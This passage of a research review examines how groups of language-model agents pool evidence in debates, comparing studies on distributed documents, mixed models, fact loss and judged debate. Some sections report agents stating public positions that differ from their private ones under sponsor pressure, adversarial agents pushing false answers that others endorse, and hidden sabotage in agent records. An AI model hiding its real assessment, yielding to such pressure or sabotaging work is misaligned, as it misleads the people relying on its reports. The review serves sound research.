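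Agents that took turns also did worse on the compatibility task. Qwen3.5-9B was right in 50 of 60 cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 53, whereas both were right in all 60 when each agent chose its facts independently. Every error in the discussions involved a missing fact, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. But the discussion format divided the 64 tokens unevenly. The first speaker was told to send at most two facts, although it had three relevant ones that would have fit. The lower scores therefore reflect how Chu and Shen allocated the tokens and are not evidence that discussion itself does harm.

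### Complete messages that models misread

A model may fail to use evidence even when it receives all of it. Chu and Shen compressed a manual with 1,024 entries into a string of hexadecimal digits that fitted within 256 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B received the complete manual and the error code, but found the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. When they raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it was right in all 25, so the message had been sufficient and the model had needed more tokens to decode it.

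Agents that asked first answered correctly in all 25 cases with the smaller allowance, and they delivered only 28 tokens to one another instead of 244. But the extra calls to the model raised total usage from about 5,100 tokens to 42,600. Shorter messages can increase total token usage if agents do a lot of reasoning to produce them.

All these tasks are synthetic, and the models are small by the standards of late 2026. Chu and Shen also told the agents the probabilities behind each task, such as how reliable the sensors were. On an ordinary question, agents would have to estimate the strength of their own evidence, and the pooling rule is sensitive to mistakes. If the three agents with the faulty machine still reported 37%, but the group put the common-evidence probability at 30% instead of 20%, the combined probability would fall from 76% to 52%.

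## Whether the overlap that matters lies in the evidence or in the models

Developers can reduce overlap in evidence by giving agents different documents, and overlap in models by running the agents on different models. Most experiments change only one kind of overlap, and their results seem to conflict.

### A forecasting study that varied both

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied both the evidence and the models. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Groups of three agents forecast each question, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median. Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while same-model groups contained three copies of one of them. Each question came with three short pieces of information, which Gemini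 had summarised from forecasters' comments. Either every agent received all three pieces (shared), or each agent received a different one (distributed).

| Models | Information | Log loss before discussion | After | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Same | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
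| Same | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Discussion improved the forecasts only in the mixed groups, by about 4%, which is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 61% to 62%. The improvement was statistically significant only when information was shared (p = 0.017). With distributed information it was slightly larger, but the results varied twice as much from question to question. Schneider and Schramm did not correct for running four tests, and with a standard correction the shared-information result would narrowly miss significance.

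They also tested each row separately, but not the differences between rows. If we treat the rows as independent, the mixed groups' advantage over same-model groups was 0.040 with shared information, about 2.5 times its standard error, and 0.030 with distributed information, only 1.1 times its standard error. In the mixed groups, distributing the information changed the benefit of discussion by 0.002, with a standard error of 0.019. The study is therefore moderate evidence that mixing models helps, but provides almost no evidence on whether distributing information does.

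Most of the harm in same-model groups came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions. The GPT-5 and Claude groups changed by less than 0.02 either way. (Schneider and Schramm give the number of same-model groups as both 606 and 202, but their test statistics fit 202.)

Schneider and Schramm had expected distributed information to make discussion more valuable, so they checked whether the information was useful. Before any discussion, agents with one piece of information or all three did not forecast significantly better than agents with none. Sharing facts that don't help the agent holding them can't be expected to help much. They suggest that the summaries may have lost important nuances or made the models overconfident.

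Their example question is also far from a hidden profile, because no agent needs the others' facts to avoid a wrong answer. It asks whether new US unemployment claims in one week of June 2025 would exceed 220,000. One agent learns that recent claims stood at 247,000, another that employers were announcing more job cuts, and the third learns which states had the largest increases and decreases. The first fact supports "yes" by itself, the second also supports "yes", and the third adds little.

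### Different documents for copies of one model

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* reports a larger benefit from distributing evidence. Its framework, InfoDelphi, forecasts 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 short documents. Three copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini in the main test) work in four steps.

1. A program ranks the documents by how well their words match the question. Every agent receives the top half, and the program deals out the rest in turn. With 30 documents, each agent reads 15 shared ones and 5 private ones.
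2. Each agent gives a probability and its reasons.
3. Each agent reads the others' probabilities and reasons, then forecasts again.
4. The program averages the forecasts as log odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 50%.

The weighting can change the result a lot. If one agent says 95% and two say 40%, a simple average gives 58%, but InfoDelphi's weighted average gives 90%.

The argument for private documents concerns correlated errors. Let ρ be the share of documents that every agent sees. InfoDelphi's theory assumes that an agent's error is

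ρ × (error from shared documents) + (1 − ρ) × (error from private documents)

If the errors from different sets of documents are independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is

*r* = ρ²*s* / [ρ²*s* + (1 − ρ)²*v*]

where *s* and *v* are the variances of the shared and private errors. When everything is shared, *r* is 1. When half is shared and the variances are equal, *r* is 0.5. By the earlier formula for effective numbers, three agents then count as 1.5 independent ones instead of one.

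This theory leaves out two sources of error. It assumes that the error from shared documents has the same variance whether agents share 15 documents or 30, so withholding documents from an agent does not make its error larger. It also has no term for errors that come from the model. Three copies of a model that misread the question in the same way would still have correlated errors, however carefully a developer divided the documents.

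In one case, all three agents put the chance that Israel would strike Iran by November 30 at 98%, citing different reports of strikes in June. After discussion they were at least 99.5% sure, but the market resolved to "no", probably because its rules required something other than those strikes. But copies can sometimes correct a shared misreading. When asked whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 *on* November 28, all three agents took the question to mean *by* that date and gave probabilities of at least 93%. After reading one another's reasons, they corrected their answers to 3%.

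### How much the split contributes

The test used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. InfoDelphi scored 0.178, compared with 0.202 for ordinary debate in which every agent saw every document. Its forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 77.9% of questions, compared with 73.9% for ordinary debate.

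InfoDelphi differs from ordinary debate in both its weighting and its private documents. The ablations, tests that change one part at a time, help separate the effects of these two differences.

| Documents | Simple average | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All shared | 0.202 | 0.193 |
| Half private | 0.196 | 0.178 |

Private documents alone improved the score by 0.006 and weighting alone by 0.009, but together they improved it by 0.024. This makes sense if an agent with a decisive private document becomes more confident than the others, since the weighting then gives that agent more influence. With confidence weighting, keeping some documents private scored 0.015 better than sharing everything. Most of that advantage came from sharing the most relevant documents and dealing out the rest, since a random split scored 0.188.

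Agents also had to exchange reasons for discussion to help. When they exchanged only forecasts, the score was 0.211, slightly worse than the 0.206 without discussion. Adding a third round worsened the score from 0.178 to 0.196. Sharing 30% of the documents instead of half gave 0.191, which *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* attributes to agents having too little common ground to understand one another's reasoning.

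These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Over three runs, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the headline score of 0.178 came from a better-than-average run. The average is only slightly better than the single all-shared result of 0.193. The paper reports that InfoDelphi significantly outperformed ordinary debate (*p* = 0.021), but that comparison includes the weighting.

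Discussion may still help when copies of a model have the same documents. Averaging five independent forecasts based on all the documents scored 0.221, while ordinary debate scored 0.202. This improvement of 0.019 is about two-thirds of the 0.028 by which discussion improved InfoDelphi, although the prompts differed, so discussion may not explain all of it.

### Different models with the same evidence

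Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, kept the evidence the same and changed the models. They adapted a three-stage procedure that researchers had used with people. Each agent first answers alone. Groups of three then talk in a simulated chat room, in messages of about seven words, until they agree or each has spoken ten times. Finally, each agent answers privately again. The mixed groups contained three small, inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

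| Task | Gain from discussion (Cohen's *d*) | Most accurate model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of disks in a jar, from 14 photographs | 0.40 | Gemini, better than the mixed groups |
| Predicting which of 100 machine-learning papers a conference had accepted | 0.25 | Claude, better than the mixed groups |
| Spotting hidden sabotage in 25 records of an AI agent's work | 0.30 | Claude, but the difference could be chance |
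| Forecasting 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup | 0.29 | Gemini, better than the mixed groups |

The gain is the improvement of each group's agreed answer over the average of its members' first answers. *Cohen's d* expresses that difference in standard deviations, and values between 0.2 and 0.5 usually count as small to medium. In the jar task, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 2.8 before discussion and 2.5 after it. On the first three tasks, agents kept the improvement when they answered privately afterwards. The World Cup task had no private final answer.

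Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also let agents see one another's estimates of the disks without talking. This improved on the agents' first answers, but discussion improved on them more. All three agents had the same photograph, so the advantage of discussion can't have come from sharing private evidence.

They then ran groups of three copies on two of the tasks. For the jars, discussion changed the copies' accuracy by at most 0.14 in either direction, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a sample of mixed groups of the same size gained 0.48. For 20 of the papers, the copies' accuracy changed by at most 0.10, while the mixed groups gained 0.26. This agrees with Schneider and Schramm's result for shared information. It is unknown whether copies would also fail to gain on the sabotage and World Cup tasks.

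Measuring improvement against the average of the members' estimates may overstate the advantage of mixing models. Suppose one model estimates a jar correctly and two others are 40% too low. Their average is 27% too low, so the group can improve by adopting the first model's estimate. Three copies of one model can't improve this way, because none is better than the others. Discussion in mixed groups may therefore work partly by identifying the best member. A developer who knew which model that was could have used it alone and done better than the mixed group on three of the four tasks. But the best model changed between tasks. Gemini was the best at jars and football but the worst at spotting sabotage.

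On the World Cup questions, part of the gain may come from higher confidence. The published forecasts imply that discussion reduced the Brier score from about 0.184 to 0.176. It also raised the average probability given to the favourite from 62.9% to 64.0%, and favourites won 35 of the 44 events (80%). Raising the favourite's probability by 1.1 points in every forecast, without any discussion, would have produced nearly half of the improvement.

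### When mixing models fails

Other experiments show that mixing models does not guarantee a better debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates within 80 mixed teams of small models scored 1.04 percentage points lower than majority votes among the same members. The teams' accuracy depended on their members' capability, not their diversity. On formal logic, however, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that groups of four or more agents did better with mixed models than with the best single model. The advantage reached 14 points with eight agents.

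Similar-looking mixtures of models can give opposite results. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters on hard arithmetic problems.

| Mixed team | Score of the mixed team | Each model debating with copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 58.8% and 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 39.3% and 20.7% |

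The team of Qwen and Llama did worse than a team of copies of either model, while the team of Llama and Ministral did better than a team of copies of either. The two models in each mixed team were about 19 points apart, so unequal ability alone does not explain the difference.

Mixed groups often contain useful disagreement and fail to use it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) calculated that always choosing the right member of a pair would remove 18% to 77% of errors on tasks that involved finding mistakes in text. In actual debates that aimed for consensus, strong agents gave up correct judgments to agree with weaker partners. The amount of available disagreement also depends on the task. On four problems in *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranged from −0.45 to +0.50.

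Giving copies of one model different instructions is cheaper than using several models but doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026), three copies of Gemma-3-12B worked on 262 hard mathematics problems. Telling one to be careful, one critical and one concise, and varying the randomness of their answers, raised the share of problems that at least one agent solved before debate from 67.8% to 70.0%. But the majority answer after debate was right at most 63.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for identical agents.

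### Why the forecasting studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly for copies of one model with different information. Discussion improved their forecasts in InfoDelphi but not in Schneider and Schramm's study. Chance may explain some of the difference. Schneider and Schramm found a Brier score change of +0.001, with a 95% interval from about −0.016 to +0.018. InfoDelphi's average improvement over three runs was 0.019, just outside that interval.

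The private evidence also differed in quality. One InfoDelphi question asked whether investors had committed between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of digital tokens. Two agents had read about a record-breaking sale and put the chance at 93% or higher. The third had a page showing commitments of $276 million and put it at 1%. After the third agent explained this, the other two also lowered their forecasts to 1%. None of the three pieces of information about unemployment claims could overturn a confident wrong forecast in this way.

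Some of InfoDelphi's documents may have contained the outcomes that agents were asked to forecast. For a similar question, an agent cited a Polymarket page that already showed the outcome. An agent that shares that page has disclosed its evidence successfully, but real forecasters would not have the page.

Useful evidence can't be the whole explanation, however, because InfoDelphi's documents did not clearly help a single agent either. An agent with no documents had a Brier score of 0.201, while one that reasoned through all of them had a worse score of 0.216, although the agent with documents was on the correct side of 50% slightly more often. A decisive figure is easy to miss among 30 documents, so splitting them may have helped partly by giving each agent fewer to read, but *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* does not test this separately.

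InfoDelphi's method was also better suited to distributed evidence. Its agents shared the most relevant documents, and it gave confident agents more weight. Schneider and Schramm instead took the median answer from agents that had no background information in common beyond the question. If only one of three agents finds a decisive fact and the others ignore it, the median won't reflect that fact.

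The conflict over mixed models has more to do with tasks and baselines. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared discussion with an average, which one poor estimate can distort badly. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* used a majority vote, which isn't affected by how wrong a minority answer is. A group that learns to disregard its worst member will therefore beat an average more easily than it will beat a vote. The studies that support mixing models for forecasts and estimates don't show that the same mix would beat a vote on questions with a single right answer.

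### Different models with different evidence

The existing experiments cover the four combinations unevenly.

| Models | Same evidence | Different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Many tests, in which discussion usually adds little to a vote or an average | HiddenBench, InfoDelphi and others, with large gains when useful facts come out |
| Different | Several tests, with gains in some mixtures and losses in others | Mainly Schneider and Schramm, whose extra information was of little use |

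Groups on HiddenBench normally consist of copies of one model, as do those in Mansuri and colleagues' experiment with private clues. The InfoDelphi paper leaves groups of mixed models to future work. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests differences in evidence and differences in models, but in separate main experiments. In one, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one of ten passages, two of which contained the evidence for a question. In another, GPT-5 and three smaller models worked on mathematics and science problems without private evidence.

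In both tests, each agent had to choose which other agent to consult, and agents often settled on one too early. GPT-5 consulted the small Qwen model in 294 of 297 cases. When the passages were distributed among agents, those that chose whom to consult did worse than those that consulted one at random. A selection rule that gave extra weight to less-tested agents improved results in both tests, but it needed feedback on whether answers were right.

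A group of different models benefits from finding its most capable agent and continuing to consult it, since that agent tends to be the same from one question to the next. Asking widely helps when the evidence differs, because the agent with the relevant passage changes with every question. A group with both differences would have to do both, since even its weakest model may hold the most important fact.

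There is some reason to expect the combination to work well. Suppose that in InfoDelphi's formula the errors from shared documents and the errors from private documents each have a variance of 1, and that the model's misreadings add 0.5. Copies of a model make the same misreadings, and different models, in the ideal case, make independent ones. Three agents are then equivalent to the following numbers of independent agents.

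| Models | All documents shared | Half of the documents private |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Different | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Giving agents different documents or using different models helps a little on its own, and doing both helps more than the sum of the separate effects, because each removes a source of correlation that the other leaves in place. These figures are only illustrative, because Kim and colleagues' measurements show that different models' mistakes are far from independent, and the calculation ignores any harm from giving each agent fewer documents.

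Mixing models may also affect how much evidence a group retains through a discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini-3 and Qwen-3.5 retained 60% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 36% for groups of three GPT versions. But one of those versions was the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, which may explain some of the difference.

A repeat of Schneider and Schramm's design would need about 900 questions, instead of their 202, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.022 in mixed groups with distributed information. Running all four combinations on HiddenBench's tasks would be more efficient, because the private facts in those tasks are known to change the answer. Researchers could then compare each mixed group with its best member as well as with its members' average. No one appears to have published such a test.

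## Whether models keep and use the evidence they hear

Dietrich and Spiekermann guarantee that talking never creates neglected complementarity over evidence the group already had, assuming nobody loses evidence along the way. Apart from what it learned in training, a language model in a debate usually has only the text in its prompt to work from, so it loses any fact that drops out of that text.

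### What follows when agents lose evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann do not analyse discussions in which members lose evidence, but the results below follow from their definitions.

In the earlier example, the two messages match 90% of the time if +1 is correct and 10% of the time if −1 is correct, but neither is informative alone. If three agents all have both messages, they vote the same way and are right 90% of the time. The messages are complementary but not dispersed, because every agent has both, so Failure 3 does not occur.

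If agent 3 loses the second message during the discussion, the group as a whole still has both messages, but agent 3 has only the first. The discussion would then have created neglected complementarity where there was none. The table compares this case with others, assuming that an agent with only one message guesses at random.

| Messages after the discussion | Does Failure 3 occur? | Majority is right |
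|---|---|---|
| All three agents have both | No | 90% |
| Agent 3 has lost one | Yes | 90% |
| Every agent has lost one, but not all the same one | Yes | 50% |
| Every agent has lost the second message | No | 50% |

In the last row, the group has lost all the useful evidence, but the formal measure records no failure because it covers only evidence the group still has. The loss appears in the information gap, which grows from zero to 40 percentage points. Discussion can't widen that gap unless someone loses evidence.

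Forgetting can even make the formal record look better. If agent 2 in the evacuation task forgot about the dam before mentioning it, the group would no longer have both the river fact and the dam fact. Failure 3 would then no longer occur for that pair, even though the group would be further from the right answer.

Discussion can newly cause Failure 3 over a set of sources the group had at the start only if every agent had all of them. Whether the sources are complementary depends only on the evidence, so they were already complementary before the discussion. If they had also been dispersed, the failure would already have occurred. Groups whose members start with the same evidence are therefore the most exposed to new failures of this kind. In the evacuation task, forgetting could create new failures only among the seven facts that all four agents know.

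### Changing an answer without losing evidence

An agent can switch from a right answer to a wrong one without forgetting any evidence. Imel and colleagues wrote a problem in which a hospital chooses a scanner supplier by price, electrical safety and repair speed. All the facts together favour Ostrava over its rival Hallum. An agent that knows only that Ostrava's price is about 8% lower would choose Ostrava. If it then hears that Hallum passed every safety inspection and reached 90% of repair callouts within two hours, it could switch to Hallum while still remembering the price difference.

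The agent now has one fact for Ostrava and two for Hallum, so it should switch to Hallum if all facts count equally. Both new facts are true, and the agent still has the old one. Its reasoning is sound, but the evidence it has is misleading.

An agent can also forget most of its evidence and keep its answer, or change only the answer it gives in public. An experiment that records only public answers can't distinguish these cases.

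### Tracking facts through a discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* tracks which facts agents mention as they debate. It uses 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories about disputed issues. GPT-5 split each one into short facts, 12 to 16 on average, and marked as critical those that could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received a position and some of the facts, then wrote an opening post that mentioned all the facts it had received. Over three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and revised their own, and GPT-5 checked which facts the new posts contained.

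After the opening post, an agent's prompt contains the question, the agent's own previous post and the posts it has received from others. It no longer includes the agent's list of facts, so a fact that nobody repeats disappears from the discussion.

The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds in which each agent read all the others' posts. Before the discussion, the share was almost 100% for every model.

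| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents that revised their posts three times without reading anyone else's lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in a discussion. This is probably partly because agents had to write a single paragraph each time, and an agent that has read several other posts has more to fit into it. GPT-4.1 also tends to be brief. It averaged 87 words when asked to describe news articles, while the Qwen and Gemini models averaged 133 and 146. The facts agents kept were more abstract than those they dropped.

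*The Deliberative Illusion* also reports that individual agents' retention scores fell by 60 to 85 percentage points, but this score falls when an agent learns new facts as well as when it forgets old ones. It is the number of original facts the agent has kept, divided by the number of distinct facts in its original list and latest post combined. An agent that keeps all five of its facts and adds five new ones would score 50%.

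In one dilemma, someone asks whether it would be wrong to let their boyfriend miss a trip abroad instead of reminding him again to renew his passport. One agent's opening post contained six facts and mentioned that the passport had expired in May 2018. After two rounds, its post no longer mentioned the passport. The agent had kept two of its six facts and picked up one from the other agents, which gave it a score of 2/7, or 29%.

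The effect of this loss on answers is less certain. A separate test used clear-cut dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given the full background. After a discussion, the majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. The agents started with partial evidence and assigned positions, so forgetting may not have caused all the errors.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely changed how many facts they retained. Disagreement at the end of a debate therefore does not show that the agents retained the evidence.

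### Choosing what to remember

Imel and colleagues also directly measure which facts are kept, but in their main experiments facts are lost when a program compresses the discussion into a short memory for the model that decides.

On HiddenBench, one method limited the memory to about 60% of the full text and kept the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned. With this memory, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 88.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% when it had a written summary. With only the private facts in memory, it chose correctly 91.3% of the time, 21.5 points higher than with every fact. Leaving out the shared facts helped because on HiddenBench they point to the wrong answer.

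CrossProfile, Imel and colleagues' own benchmark, tests whether rare facts are worth keeping when they are not always the useful ones. It has 60 decisions like the scanner purchase, each with five useful facts, three misleading ones and four irrelevant ones. For each of these three types, either all four agents know the facts or only one agent knows each fact. Each decision therefore has eight identically worded versions.

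| Who knows what | Rarest facts kept first | Earliest facts kept first |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts private, misleading facts shared | 90–97% | 11–31% |
| Useful facts shared, misleading facts private | 18–40% | 92–96% |
| Average of all eight versions, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 61.0% |

The two rules have opposite results because the first speaker states every shared fact, so keeping the earliest facts mostly means keeping the shared ones. Keeping facts at random averaged 64.5%, slightly better than either rule.

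Keeping the facts that bear on the decision criteria seems safer and averaged 72.6% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B. But in the classic hidden profile, it was 20 to 32 points less accurate than keeping the rarest facts, depending on the model. Even a perfect relevance filter had this problem, because Hallum's safety record is just as relevant as Ostrava's.

A memory can contain only true and relevant facts and still lead to the wrong answer, because accuracy depended most on which option the surviving facts favoured. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 13.5% of the time when those facts put the right option two points behind, 76.0% when they put it two points ahead, and 96.2% when they put it at least four points ahead.

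In these experiments, a script made the agents state all their facts. When agents discussed HiddenBench tasks freely, the choice of memory made no detectable difference. Agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, according to a text-matching test that would miss paraphrases. A reader with the complete transcript chose correctly in 25.6% of cases, compared with 35.9% for a reader with no notes and 89.7% for one with all the facts. The agents had never disclosed most of the evidence, which could look like forgetting to someone who saw only their final answers.

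### Right answers abandoned in debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tracks agents' answers rather than facts. In its experiments, groups of three agents debated for two rounds, running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. The majority answer became less accurate in all ten combinations of models on common-sense questions and in seven of ten on general knowledge. On school mathematics, it became more accurate in six of ten. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent had given it.

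Overall, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so their average accuracy fell. This doesn't show that they found wrong answers more persuasive than right ones. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right at first, and agents abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 20% of the wrong ones. Then 7.5 answers change from right to wrong and only 5 from wrong to right, even though each wrong answer is twice as likely to change.

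These reversals do not show evidence loss either, because the agent's prompt in every round contained the question and its own previous response. Agents may also change their answers just because they are asked to reconsider, so debate needs to be compared with reconsidering without debate. *The Cost of Consensus* found that, on hard general-knowledge questions, agents correcting their own work in isolation did at least as well as debating agents for all three models it tested.

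*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* shows that extra information can cause errors even when agents forget nothing. Three agents running GLM-4.7-Flash debated ethical questions and were right 87.7% of the time. Giving one agent a false fact lowered the group's accuracy by 15.8 points, and giving it to all three lowered accuracy by 32.5 points. A true and relevant passage had no significant effect, so the false content caused the drop rather than the additional text.

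An agent could also reverse its answer because it forgot what it first thought. A test in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) makes this explanation less likely. Shao recreated 100 human discussions of the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. For this rule, the right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers. A separate agent replaced each participant and started with that person's answer.

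In the main version, Shao reminded the agents of their starting answers on every turn. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only 34.6% of agents in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode kept those answers throughout. Groups given the reminders agreed at least as often as groups given only an instruction to stay in role. Because the starting answers were still in the prompt, most of these changes must have a cause other than forgetting. Many of the changes were improvements, and individual accuracy in reasoning mode rose from 11% to 85%. The agents may also have given up their starting answers more easily because they hadn't worked them out themselves.

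Agent groups reached full agreement more often than human groups did. Of the 45 human groups where everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the corresponding agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7% of the reasoning groups agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Some of this agreement did not depend on discussion. When reasoning agents could not see one another's messages, 91% of groups still gave identical answers on the original puzzle. In chat mode, seeing the messages raised agreement from 31% to 87% of groups, with correct agreement rising from 26.3% to 55.0% and wrong agreement from 4.7% to 32.0%. Shao scored the agents' answers but did not measure whether they retained the arguments they had read.

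### Public statements and private answers

An agent may also keep its view but hide it. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in conversations about a promotion, a political bill and an academic manuscript. On every turn, the agent gave a public response and an off-the-record response that the other agent never saw. Some prompts gave one of the two agents a reason to agree with the other, such as a debt to a sponsor.

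That agent's public and private positions differed on 39.9% of turns, compared with 2.8% when the prompt added no such context. The rate ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one case, an agent publicly supported a promotion out of loyalty to its sponsor but wrote privately that the evidence was still insufficient, so it had not forgotten the evidence and had changed only its public position.

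Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-record responses as the models' true beliefs. The decisions have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the pressure made the agents less accurate. The low rate of concealment without added context suggests that ordinary debates between equals may produce less of it.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for an agent's original view in the model's internal activity instead of asking the agent for it. It examines questions whose answers depend on an intermediate premise. For example, to name the currency used where a landmark stands, a model first has to identify the country. In some agents that gave in to a majority, the internal activity still represented their original premise. This is evidence that the information remained in the model, but not that the agent still believed it.

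Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when three adversaries kept repeating a false answer to seven ordinary agents. The ordinary agents gave the false answer privately on 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly on only 19.7%. When asked for their own views, they kept 86.4% of their false answers, so most of those answers were not just reports of what the group had concluded. Agents that still gave the right answer in private rejected the false claim in public on only 61.9% of turns, which left others with less reason to doubt it.

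Models that answered correctly before the discussion did not reliably do so afterwards. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's HY3 each got 85% of the facts right before the discussion. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer on 80% of the facts it had originally got right, and HY3 did so on 25%.

A secret final ballot would recover views that agents hide under social pressure, but it would not help in discussions like those Huang and colleagues studied, where the agents' private answers are worse than their public statements suggest.

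### Long conversations and speaking order

Huang and colleagues' discussions last 16 rounds, but agents see only the current round and the five before it, so they eventually lose sight of any correction that nobody repeats. But about 80% of the final number of false answers had appeared by the fourth round, so forgetting over a long conversation can't be the main cause.

The order of speakers may matter more. Among agents that began a round with the right answer but publicly endorsed the false one, 45.5% gave the false answer privately afterwards if all three adversaries had spoken before them, compared with 24.0% if none had. This comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because it includes only agents that endorsed the false answer. Those that spoke after the adversaries may have endorsed it because they were already persuaded.

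A single model may also use evidence in some positions in a list better than in others. Imel and colleagues therefore kept the facts in the same order when they shuffled the labels showing who had stated them. Accuracy in classic hidden profiles still rose, so the labels affected accuracy independently of the order of the facts.

### Keeping the facts in the prompt

Developers can prevent some evidence loss through the way they set up the debate. In HiddenBench, each agent's facts stay in its instructions, where it can read them throughout the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, the facts disappear after the opening post. Repeating each agent's original facts in every round would keep them available, but preserving what an agent learns from others requires a shared record.

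*The Deliberative Illusion* proposes a shared list of evidence but does not test one. Li and colleagues ran the closest test, adding an agent that summarised what the others had disclosed. Both models they tested were still much less accurate than when agents were forced to disclose their evidence, because a summary can't include facts that no agent has mentioned.

Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 30.8 points when it answered from the full transcript, with no detectable change for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's accuracy also came to depend on which facts the memory kept. Under the new instruction, Llama was right 57.1% of the time when the memory kept the rarest facts and 22.9% when it kept the earliest. In the original discussions, it was right about 29% of the time under either rule.

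Models give extra weight to widely held facts, so a shared list should probably leave out how many agents stated each fact, at least when a developer gave the agents the same documents. But when the widely known facts were the useful ones, leaving out the counts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10.6 points.

A model may not use what it reads even when given a complete list of facts without labels. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option in the classic hidden profile only about 69% of the time with every fact in its prompt, although the facts favoured that option by two points.

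## Whether a judge corrects the debaters' errors or shares them

Agents in a multi-agent debate can outvote a member that makes a mistake, but in a judged debate the judge decides alone and cannot be outvoted. The judge also receives the evidence only through two debaters, who each argue for one answer.

A judge's accuracy depends on its starting belief as well as on the quality of the debate, and a model judge may start out leaning towards the same mistake the debaters would make. Suppose a judge considers the wrong answer four times as likely as the right one, then hears a debate that it treats as three-to-one evidence for the right answer. The odds in favour of the wrong answer fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so the judge still picks it. A judge that started undecided would have picked the right answer after the same debate.

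### Debaters who have read what the judge has not

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotes appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser that argued for one answer, a format called *consultancy*.

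| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agreed with it would have scored 50%. A model that read the story itself scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap for model judges. Making debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it.

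Both debaters read the same story, so neither had evidence that the other lacked. The experiment therefore tests whether debaters can convey evidence to the judge, not whether they can combine different evidence. Giving each side an advocate keeps the leading side from staying silent, as it does in Bauer and Haret's model, but a debater can still present the wrong evidence. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotes.

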